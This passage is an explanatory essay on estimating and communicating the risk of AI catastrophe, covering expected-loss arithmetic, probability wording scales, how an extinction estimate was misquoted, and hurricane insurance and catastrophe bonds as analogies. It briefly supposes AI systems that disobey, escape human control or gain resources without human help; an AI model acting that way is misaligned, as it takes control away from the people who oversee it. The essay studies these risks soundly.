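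In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a more technical challenge to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He showed in his "dismal theorem" that, under certain assumptions, the expected cost of climate change is infinite. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer you are. In one common version, if consumption falls to a fraction c of normal, the harm grows in proportion to 1/c². A fall to a tenth of normal then counts as 100 units of harm, and a fall to a hundredth as 10,000.

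Now suppose the probabilities have a heavy tail, so that each tenfold worse outcome is only ten times less likely:

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The products keep growing, so their sum has no limit. A society that took this literally would spend nearly all its income on prevention. With a thinner tail, the probabilities would fall faster than the harm grew, and the sum would be finite. Weitzman argued that we don't know which kind of tail we face with climate change. In the estimates he discussed, doubling carbon dioxide had about a 5% chance of causing more than five degrees of warming. As Phillips-Robins explains, a normal distribution would leave little chance of more than about six degrees, while a heavy tail could leave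 over a 1% chance of more than ten.

The obvious objection is that no loss is infinite, since extinction sets a limit and people accept small risks of their own death in exchange for other things. But the expected harm then depends heavily on where we put the limit. In the example above, we could treat any fall in consumption below a certain floor as no worse than a fall to that floor. Lowering the floor from a thousandth of normal consumption to a ten-thousandth would then make the expected harm about ten times as large. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should still calculate costs and benefits, but treat the results as rough indications and also explain in plain terms why a policy makes sense.

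If we count only deaths among people now alive, the expected loss from AI is finite, because no disaster can kill more than 8.3 billion of them. Weitzman's result still suggests that rare, extreme outcomes may account for most of that expected loss, even though we know least about them.

Kolt proposes that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give extra weight to the worst cases. Expected loss already counts a disaster with a million deaths as a thousand times worse than one with a thousand deaths, and this weight would be added to that difference. The NRC's advisers suggested a similar adjustment in 1980, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If we use it as an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000 deaths. In its chemical guidance, HSE instead preferred plain expected deaths, after researchers questioned such formulas. Extra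 weight is easiest to defend when a disaster would also destroy the hospitals, governments and trade that people need to recover, because a death count omits that damage.

### What we can justify without extinction

Many people who doubt that AI could cause extinction support some of the same measures as people who fear it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, object to a public statement that called for making extinction risk from AI a global priority. They think people using AI will be able to cause any given harm well before an AI system could by itself. They still want precautions, and institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare us for new ones. Bengio, who is much more worried about superhuman AI, recommends capability tests, licensing, reporting requirements and audits. He also calls human survival a low standard,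 since nuclear explosions and chemical pollution justified preventive measures without wiping us out.

We can check whether the risk of large-scale catastrophe is enough to justify the cost of measures like these. Suppose a worldwide system of tests and audits costs $2 billion a year, or $50 billion over 25 years, and its only benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that kills exactly 830 million people. Suppose we also value each death prevented at $1 million, which is well below HSE's figure.

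| Probability by 2050 | Expected deaths | Expected loss | Share of the risk the system must remove to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 830,000 | $830 billion | 6% |
| 2% | 16.6 million | $16.6 trillion | 0.3% |
| 10% | 83 million | $83 trillion | 0.06% |

For someone who puts the probability at 2%, the system would pay for itself if it prevented one in every 330 such catastrophes. Someone who puts it at 0.1% needs more confidence that testing works but might still support it, and neither person has to believe that AI could kill everyone.

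The case for expensive precautions depends on the possibility of disasters much larger than those that only just reach LEAP's lower threshold. At that threshold, a 62% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $62 billion, so the system would have to remove about four fifths of the risk to justify its cost. If the event killed 50 people and did little other damage, the expected loss would be only $31 million.

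The case for acting is strongest for measures that help against several kinds of disaster. Saeri and colleagues point out that one AI model could assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards on the model may reduce all of these risks. Their examples include protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and filtering dangerous requests. Disease surveillance and backup power for hospitals would also save lives in disasters unrelated to AI.

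A long worldwide halt to AI development is harder to justify this way. If it cost $2 trillion a year in lost benefits, it would cost $50 trillion over 25 years. That is three times the expected loss in the table at a probability of 2%, so even a halt that removed all the risk would not be worth it. At 10%, it could be. A 1% chance of extinction would also change the answer, because it adds 83 million expected deaths, or $83 trillion, without counting anyone not yet born. The case for a long halt therefore depends on a high probability of large-scale catastrophe, a real chance of extinction or a much lower estimate of what AI is worth. A short pause to fix a known fault is far easier to justify, because it costs less and targets a particular danger.

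Some measures make sense only if we care about humanity's survival for its own sake. A $10 billion refuge, for example, could keep 10,000 people alive through a disaster that killed everyone else. If the disaster had a 0.5% chance, the refuge would save 50 lives in expectation, at $200 million each. Vaccines or safer roads would save far more people for that money. The refuge might still be a bargain for someone who agrees with Parfit that losing the last survivors would be much worse than losing almost everyone else. Similarly, supporters of work aimed only at preventing a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive and comfortable can't justify it by the prospect of mass death. They have to argue that human self-government is worth the cost.

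## Saying how likely it is, in words and numbers

People who decide on precautions usually get their probabilities from someone else, often in words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounts in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*.

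Kent's colleagues had discussed the wording and thought they agreed. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, call this an "illusion of communication", in which people assume everyone understands a word as they do. Paul Christiano's "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI could easily create the same illusion. Two readers might both agree with him, one thinking of 2% and the other of 40%.

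### Two official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and the US intelligence agencies have both tried to solve this problem by giving each word a numerical range. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's scale, and *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015) sets out the American one, known as ICD 203. The table applies both scales to four probabilities of harm from AI.

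| Probability | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (LEAP experts, a tenth of humanity by 2030) | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) | None, because the scale starts at 1% |
| 2% (LEAP experts, a tenth of humanity by 2050) | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) | Almost no chance, or remote (1–5%) |
| 10% (Hubinger's lower bound for extinction) | Very unlikely (0–10%) | Very unlikely, or highly improbable (5–20%) |
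| 62% (LEAP experts, 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050) | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Likely, or probable (55–80%) |

On both scales, a 10% chance is "very unlikely". But a 15% chance is still "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. A climate scientist can call a 3% chance "very unlikely", while an analyst should say "almost no chance". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares scales from other organisations, including the European Food Safety Authority, where "likely" means 66–90%, and NATO, where it means 60–90%.

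Neither scale is much use for small probabilities of enormous disasters. The IPCC's term for 0.3% also covers one in a million, and intelligence analysts have no term for either probability. If the disaster would kill 830 million people, the expected loss is about 2.5 million deaths at 0.3% and 830 at one in a million. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer numbers, and advise authors who have enough information to give a range such as 90–95% instead of using the words. They also forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

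Fixed scales also conflict with how people talk about danger, since what they mean by a word can depend on how serious the outcome is. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it as low as 8%, possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to someone deciding whether to ski a slope. A researcher who calls a 10% chance of extinction "likely" may be using the word in the same way.

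Words also draw attention either to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't. In an experiment described in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that it had "some possibility" of being effective as when they read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Other people had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Similarly, a company that calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" and a campaigner who calls it "a real possibility" may both mean 5%.

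### How readers interpret the words

Budescu and colleagues tested whether people understand the IPCC's probability terms as intended. They asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group had no guidance, a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

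The IPCC defined "very unlikely" as less than 10%. Only 4.6% of the people without guidance gave a range that fitted this definition, and access to the table raised the figure to 7.5%. Without numbers in the text, the median best estimate was 33% for both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". With numbers in the text, the median fell to 17% for "very unlikely" and 24% for "unlikely". Across the four main terms, the share of best estimates outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41%.

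This suggests that words can exaggerate a small risk even when the writer means to reassure. Someone who describes LEAP's 2% as "very unlikely" could leave a typical reader thinking of 33%. Part of the effect may come from the sentences themselves, one of which said it was very unlikely that heat waves and similar events would *not* become more frequent, which is hard to follow. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

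In a later study by Budescu and others, over 11,000 people in 24 countries read the sentences in 17 languages. Most took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. Printing numbers beside the words raised average consistency with the guidelines from 27% to 40%, and roughly doubled it for the most extreme terms. People who had only a link to the table opened it about one time in eight.

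Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203, whose ranges, unlike the IPCC's, don't overlap. Their 924 participants, mostly Australians, read statements from US intelligence reports. The researchers compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, the overlap with the official 5–20% would be 10/19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with a link to the table and 66% with the numbers in brackets after the words.

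The 66% is less impressive than it sounds, because people could have scored 100% by copying the range in front of them. But it is still twice the figure for words alone, and adding numbers takes very little effort. A Canadian intelligence unit tried it for eight years, with phrases like "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first because they worried that readers would mistake the figures for scientific measurements, and Gold has the same worry about AI. According to the unit's own account, people got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

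### From reading a number to acting on it

People can understand a small probability and still give it too much or too little weight. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people to choose between losing 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both options have the same expected loss, but 83% chose the certain loss, as buyers of insurance do. When the same amounts were gains, 72% chose the gamble, as buyers of lottery tickets do.

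In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for this pattern. A person acts as if a stated probability p had the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Estimates from the choices of 25 graduate students put γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 1% probability gets a weight of about 5.5%.

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
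|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |

The weight measures how much a probability influences a decision, so someone can know that the chance of a loss is 1% and still pay for protection as if it were 4%. The formula also implies that people will undervalue some reductions in risk. A policy that lowered the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would cut the expected loss by nine tenths, but the weight would fall by only about three quarters. These figures come from small gambles, though, and nobody knows how well they apply to the end of civilisation. Kahneman and Tversky thought the pattern was unreliable close to zero, where people may ignore a probability altogether.

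People who learn about a risk from experience tend to do the opposite. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev, one group read descriptions of gambles, while another learned about them by pressing buttons on a screen and seeing the results. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Many in the second group had probably seen the large loss rarely or never, because they didn't press the buttons for long. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10% probability.

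This may partly explain why people react so differently to AI risk. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for years without a disaster has learned from experience that it is safe, while someone who reads that an expert gives extinction a 10% chance has only a description of the risk to go on. Neither reaction is good evidence of the actual risk. Daily use of today's models, for instance, is little guide to how safe future ones will be.

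Strong emotions can make people almost ignore how likely an outcome is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article, which drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10.

Sunstein also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described plainly, the median was $25 for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and $100 for 1 in 100,000. When the description emphasized how gruesome and painful the cancer was, the median was $100 for both. If people react to extinction the same way, a 1% chance and a 10% chance may cause the same alarm, and a company that reduced the risk tenfold would get little credit for it.

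Writers can't remove these effects, but they can avoid making them worse. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving the chance of survival alongside the chance of death, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Frequencies such as "20 in 100" are easy to understand but can be more frightening than percentages. Paul Slovic and colleagues found in 2000 that 21% of clinicians would refuse to discharge a psychiatric patient described as having a 20% chance of becoming violent, but 41% would refuse if they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent. Frequencies also sound like counts of past cases, which is a drawback when the event has never happened.

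### Trust and distraction

Experts sometimes avoid admitting uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with a total of 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, people read about subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of this decline, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

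Those experiments concerned quantities that people had tried to measure, so they don't show how people would react to a wide range for an unprecedented catastrophe. But they do undermine the idea that words are the safer choice. *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex study of over 4,000 UK residents that also undermines it. In that study, some of the IPCC's terms made people think scientists were "divided" or their predictions were implausible.

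Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that it makes us worry less about harm AI is already causing. One public database lists over 1,600 real incidents. In one incident, a man blackmailed a relative with AI-generated sexual images. In another, scammers used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

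In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people worry less about immediate harms, such as biased decisions. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

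This is good evidence against the simplest form of Shendruk's argument, that people have a fixed amount of worry. But an opinion survey measures what people say after reading a few headlines. Legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects in legislatures and the press. The experiments also didn't test whether attention to AI reduces attention to other dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics.

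### How "the next decade" became 2030

Even a clear estimate, such as Evan Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade", can change as people repeat it. Stanciuc quoted it in full the next day, and the headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept both the "over" and the time horizon.

Other reports that week were less careful. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) left out "more than", and its summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's sentence. This could change the meaning a great deal, because if safeguards were likely and effective, a 10% risk without them might be a 1% risk overall. *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (The News International, 2026) gives the horizon as "within the next decade" in the article but "within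 the decade" under the headline, which a reader could easily take to mean by 2030.

The explicit date seems to have come from combining two people's statements. Jacob Coxon had given a deadline, "by the end of the decade", but no probability (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*). Chen's article *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) reported both men's words correctly, but its headline attributed Hubinger's number and Coxon's deadline to Coxon. On September 16, Shendruk quoted Hubinger accurately, but a few lines later called the same figure a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Five days later, the date appeared in an Irish Times headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

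If the yearly risk is constant, the change more than doubles the risk, because 10% by the end of 2030 implies about 22% by September 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends. The Irish Times did also give the other side of the estimate, that humanity had an almost 90% chance of still existing.

Hubinger could have made the mistake less likely by writing "by September 2036". Relative dates become less accurate as they age, and some are vague from the start. In an old survey of intelligence analysts and policy officials, published by the CIA, 19% thought "next few years" meant two to three years, 30% thought two to four and 34% two to five. Samuel Marks used the same time frame in his warning about extinction. Even "by 2030" is ambiguous, because it could mean by the first or the last day of that year.

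### Harford's objection

Some people think we should stop asking for these numbers. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI and preventing it from killing everyone, though he agrees we need those conversations. He points out that many predictions are small talk or attempts to get attention or build a reputation.

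Harford adds that a forecast can be accurate and still useless. He repeats a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been exactly right, but the planners hadn't thought about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% without considering what the disaster would be makes a similar mistake, because the number alone doesn't help anyone choose between guarding virus laboratories and guarding power grids.

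The best argument for using numbers is that without them, people may not notice that they disagree. Kent's colleagues found out only because he asked them for odds. Two politicians could both say that AI poses serious risks, even if one puts the chance of losing a tenth of humanity at 0.1% and the other at 10%. They might work together happily until someone proposed a worldwide halt to AI development, and then they would probably accuse each other of bad faith, because a halt could be justified at 10% but not at 0.1%.

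Harford makes part of this reply himself when he cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's complaint about experts who say that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis without defining a crisis or setting a deadline. He is also fairly sympathetic to AIRO, a dashboard of AI forecasts that Tetlock helped to develop, because it covers smaller losses that people can observe. His objection is therefore strongest against an undefined p(doom) and much weaker against the probability of a specific event. It still makes sense to discuss the event before the number.

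### Writing a complete statement

To avoid these problems, an estimate should specify the event and a severity threshold, or readers will supply their own, as they did with Dario Amodei's 25%. Budescu and colleagues found that vagueness about the event can also change how people interpret the probability. People gave "likely" a higher number when it described "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than when it described a specific rise in sea level. An estimate should also give the date by which the event would happen, any conditions, and a number or range. It should state its basis so that readers don't mistake a judgement for a measurement.

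ODNI asks for much the same from intelligence analysts, who must address "the likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome and explain the assumptions behind their judgements. They should also say what would change their minds and how a judgement differs from earlier ones, which matters for forecasts that change often. AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 was 6% on September 10, 2026, but Harford reported it as less than 5%, probably because he looked at a later update.

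Consider the sentence "There is a real risk of an AI catastrophe in the next few years." Rosa, who thinks the risk is low, and Karim, who thinks it is high, could both have written it. They can agree on the first three improvements:

1. Event: "There is a real risk that, in the next few years, a disaster that would not have happened without AI will kill a great many people."
2. Threshold: "There is a real risk that, in the next few years, a disaster that would not have happened without AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years."
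3. Horizon: "There is a real risk that a disaster that starts before January 1, 2031, and would not have happened without AI, will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years."

They then have to replace "a real risk" with a number. A range is useful too, provided they explain what it means. Here it is where each of them thinks their estimate might end up after a few months of further study. The most important condition is how fast AI improves, so each gives a figure with and without rapid progress. Rosa's finished statement is:

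> "I think there is a 0.3% chance, or 3 in 1,000, of a disaster that would not have happened without AI, starts before January 1, 2031, and kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With more study, I might settle anywhere from 0.1% to 1%. My estimate allows for the safeguards I expect. I think there is a 20% chance of rapid AI progress before 2031. With it, I would put the risk at 1.1%, and without it at 0.1%. The 0.3% figure is a judgement, and it matches the median of the LEAP experts in June 2026."

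Karim's is:

> "I think there is a 10% chance, or 100 in 1,000, of a disaster that starts before January 1, 2031, kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and would not have happened without AI. With more study, I might settle anywhere from 3% to 25%. I have allowed for the safeguards I expect. I think there is a 50% chance of rapid AI progress before 2031. I would put the risk at 18% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't. This is a judgement, based mainly on my belief that nobody knows how to control the systems that rapid progress would produce. Most forecasters give a much lower figure."

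Each set of figures is consistent. Rosa's overall estimate is 0.2 × 1.1% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 0.3%, and Karim's is 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 2%, or 10%. Their disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress explains little of the gap, because even if both became certain of rapid progress, Karim's estimate would be about 16 times Rosa's. They would do better to discuss whether people can control very capable AI, which is the kind of conversation Harford wants.

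Few newspapers would print either statement in full, so Rosa and Karim should each have a one-sentence version that keeps the number, the threshold and the date. Karim could say, "I think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster by the end of 2030 that kills over a tenth of humanity, and a 90% chance that it won't."

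## The comparison with rare severe hurricanes

Someone who believes that AI could cause a large-scale catastrophe, but probably won't, could use hurricanes to explain how these beliefs are consistent. In most years, no hurricane of the most severe kind hits the United States, but over a century a few storms cause most of the damage. Nobody expects a hurricane to end humanity, but few people think it foolish to put storm shutters on a house in Miami.

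AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) discusses insurance for AI and cites Florida hurricanes as a precedent for covering rare, extremely harmful events. Edta, in *ai as a natural disaster*, compares AI to natural disasters in general to persuade people that a very capable AI would be dangerous whether or not it wanted to hurt anyone. Neither uses hurricanes to explain what a small probability of catastrophe means, so that comparison should be judged as an illustration, not as an argument either source makes.

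### Strong storms and costly storms

The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* rates hurricanes from 1 to 5 by their maximum sustained wind speed. Those in Category 3 and above are called "major" hurricanes. Category 5 begins at 157 mph, and the Center warns that such winds will destroy a high percentage of framed houses and leave most of the area uninhabitable for weeks or months.

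Only four hurricanes have struck the continental United States at Category 5 strength. Senesac's *One of Four* lists them as the Labor Day hurricane of 1935, Camille in 1969, Andrew in 1992 and Michael in 2018. The official list of landfalls, given in Landsea's *What is the complete list of continental U.S. landfalling hurricanes?*, begins in 1851. From then until 2023, a Category 5 hurricane made landfall once every 43 years on average, which is a chance of about 2.3% a year.

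Even 173 years of records leave this rate uncertain. If such landfalls happen at random at a constant rate, a count of four is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of anywhere from one every 17 years to one every 160 years. The count itself has also changed, because meteorologists first rated both Andrew and Michael as Category 4 and upgraded them to Category 5 after reanalyzing the measurements.

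Researchers comparing storm damage across periods have to adjust for growth in coastal population and wealth. Blake, Rappaport and colleagues ranked American storms by cost at the time, by cost adjusted for inflation, and by what they would have cost with the population and wealth of 2004. The last method comes from a 1998 paper by Roger Pielke and Christopher Landsea, who found that major hurricanes made up 21% of the tropical storms and hurricanes that reached the US coast but did 83% of the damage. The typical Category 4 landfall did about 250 times as much damage as the typical Category 1.

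The hurricanes in the highest category aren't always the most destructive, because the scale measures wind and not flooding. Katrina was a Category 3 storm when it hit Louisiana in 2005, but it killed well over a thousand people and did about $125 billion of damage, far more than the Category 5 storms Camille and Michael. The capability thresholds that AI companies use have a similar weakness, because they describe how powerful a system is, but the harm also depends on the defenses against it.

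### What a "100-year" event means

Engineers and insurers often describe a rare event by its return period, which is one divided by its yearly probability. A "100-year" storm has a 1% chance of happening in any one year. The chance of at least one such storm is 9.6% over a decade and 26% over a 30-year mortgage. US law requires buyers with federally backed mortgages to have flood insurance if the building is in a zone with at least a 1% yearly chance of flooding.

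Evan Hubinger's lower bound for extinction from AI, 10% in ten years, implies almost the same yearly risk. The table converts this bound and two of the LEAP experts' forecasts into return periods, assuming the yearly risk stays constant.

| Event | Yearly chance | Return period | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (LEAP, 62% by 2050) | 3.9% | 26 years | 69% |
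| Category 5 landfall in the continental US | 2.3% | 43 years | 50% |
| Extinction from AI (Hubinger, 10% in ten years) | 1.05% | 95 years | 27% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity (LEAP, 2% by 2050) | 0.08% | about 1,200 years | 2.4% |

By these figures, Hubinger considers extinction at least as likely each year as the flood that American homeowners must insure against. The conversion is not evidence for or against his estimate. A return period is an odd measure for extinction, which could happen only once, and the yearly risk from AI will probably change long before 95 years have passed.

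Return periods are also easy to misread. Many people think a "100-year flood" comes once a century, so a town that has just had one seems safe for decades. Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published experiments in 2018 in which people who read a return period tended to judge a flood more likely the longer it had been since the last one. Giving people the chance of a flood each year as a percentage worked better.

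Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found in 2006 that people saw more danger in a flood risk stated over 30 years than in the same risk stated for one year. Calling AI extinction a "95-year event" would therefore probably worry people less than describing the same risk as "10% in ten years".

### How insurers model a storm

Insurers have too few past claims from Category 5 storms in Miami to set a price by averaging them, so catastrophe models use simulated storms instead. The hazard part of a model uses the historical record and the physics of storms to generate tens of thousands of years of possible hurricanes, then calculates the wind at each address. The exposure part lists the buildings and their values. The vulnerability part estimates what share of a building's value a given wind destroys. Adding up the damage from each simulated storm gives a loss curve, an exceedance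 curve for money instead of deaths.

As a simplified example of how the parts combine, suppose a town has 1,000 houses worth $300,000 each and gets at most one hurricane a year.

| Storm | Yearly chance | Share of value lost | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1–2 | 5% | 2% | $6 million | $300,000 |
| Category 3–4 | 1.5% | 20% | $60 million | $900,000 |
| Category 5 | 0.2% | 70% | $210 million | $420,000 |

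The expected loss is $1.62 million a year, and major hurricanes account for 81% of it although they are only a quarter of the storms. Reading up from the bottom of the table gives the loss curve. Each year the town has a 0.2% chance of losing at least $210 million, a 1.7% chance of losing at least $60 million, and a 6.7% chance of losing at least $6 million. The town can also use the model to decide whether to strengthen its roofs. If stronger roofs cost $5,000 a house and halved the damage from Category 3 and 4 storms, they would save $450,000 a year on average and pay for themselves in about 11 years.

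Benthall applies the same formula, hazard × exposure × vulnerability, to extinction from AI. The exposure is enormous because it includes every human life from the disaster until the Sun burns out. But he thinks "AI" is far too imprecise a name for a hazard. Anyone filling in the first column of the table has to decide whether the hazard is a stolen model, a faulty one or a disobedient one.

The three factors are also harder to separate for AI. Computer attackers look for the weakest networks, so a network's weakness can make an attack more likely as well as more damaging, whereas a hurricane's path doesn't depend on which houses have weak roofs. People can also reduce the hazard itself by making safer models, but a town can't control its weather.

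### What changed after Andrew

Catastrophe models existed before Hurricane Andrew, but most insurers made little use of them and relied mainly on their own recent losses. Those losses came from decades when few severe storms hit Florida, while many houses were built along its coast. Pielke and Landsea estimate that the hurricane that struck Miami in 1926 would have done more than twice as much damage as Andrew if it had struck in the 1990s. An insurer who looked only at recent claims would not have known that such a loss was possible.

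Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall in August 1992, the modelling company Applied Insurance Research told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers found this hard to believe, because the costliest hurricane until then, Hugo in 1989, had cost them about $4 billion. Insurers eventually paid about $15.5 billion for Andrew, and at least eight of them failed. The industry then widely adopted hurricane models, and in 1995 Florida set up a commission to review them.

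Florida also changed how people build. Inspectors found that many houses had broken apart because builders had ignored the existing code. The counties around Miami tightened their rules in 1994, and a statewide code took effect in 2002. Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done estimated in 2018 that the statewide code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72% and saved about six dollars for every dollar it added to the cost of building.

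Someone had modelled a loss the size of Hurricane Andrew's before it happened, which is encouraging for people who want to prepare for AI disasters. But most insurers and legislators acted only after the storm. Carpenter proposes that insurers price imaginary AI disasters to try to learn from them before a real one happens. However, the modellers of 1992 knew how hurricane winds damage a roof, and nobody yet knows as much about how an AI attack would affect a power grid.

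### Jamaica's bond and a bond for AI

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, as a Category 5 storm with winds of about 185 mph. It killed at least 45 people there. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or about 41% of the country's yearly output.

Jamaica had prepared for a storm like this by arranging a catastrophe bond through the World Bank in 2024. Investors put up $150 million and received interest well above the usual rate. If no severe hurricane hit Jamaica before the bond expired at the end of 2027, they would get their money back. If one did, Jamaica would keep some or all of it. The payout depended on the storm's path and central air pressure, so nobody had to inspect the damage first. Melissa's pressure was low enough for Jamaica to receive the full $150 million, and the World Bank announced the payout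 within two weeks.

The money covered less than 2% of the damage. The bond was one layer of a larger plan that also included reserves, credit and a regional insurance pool, and it was meant to provide cash quickly, before loans and aid arrived. A harmful storm could also fail to trigger a payment. Hurricane Beryl did a good deal of damage when it passed along Jamaica's south coast in July 2024, but the bond paid nothing because the storm's central pressure wasn't low enough in the places the contract specified.

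AI Frontiers proposes that AI developers issue similar bonds. Each developer would make yearly payments to investors, whose money would be held in safe assets and go to victims if a defined AI disaster occurred. The proposal uses a rough guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because that figure is so uncertain, it adds four to six times the expected loss as compensation, compared with historical multiples of about two to five. Developers would pay 10% to 14% of the sum covered each year. If five large companies each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

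These payments leave a wide margin for error, since investors would break even on average if the expected loss were five to seven times the guess. But the cover is small. Even $500 million is only half a percent of the $100 billion in LEAP's lowest threshold. AI Frontiers hopes cover will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still be far less than the losses from a large-scale catastrophe.

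A payout trigger would also be harder to define for AI than for hurricanes. AI Frontiers considers court judgments, industry-wide losses and measurable events, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human help. Courts are slow, and sharing losses across the industry weakens each company's reason to be careful. A measurable event would allow quick payment, but a developer could influence the measurement in a way that Jamaica can't influence a hurricane's air pressure.

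Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in the Caribbean has little effect on the stock market. A disaster that triggered an AI bond would probably also make AI shares collapse, so buyers could lose on both. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes a similar problem for ordinary insurance. If thousands of businesses use one model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer can't spread that risk across its customers as it does with house fires, so the losses would be more like those from terrorism or a pandemic. CSIS also reports that OpenAI's cover is limited to roughly $300 million, and recommends a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers.

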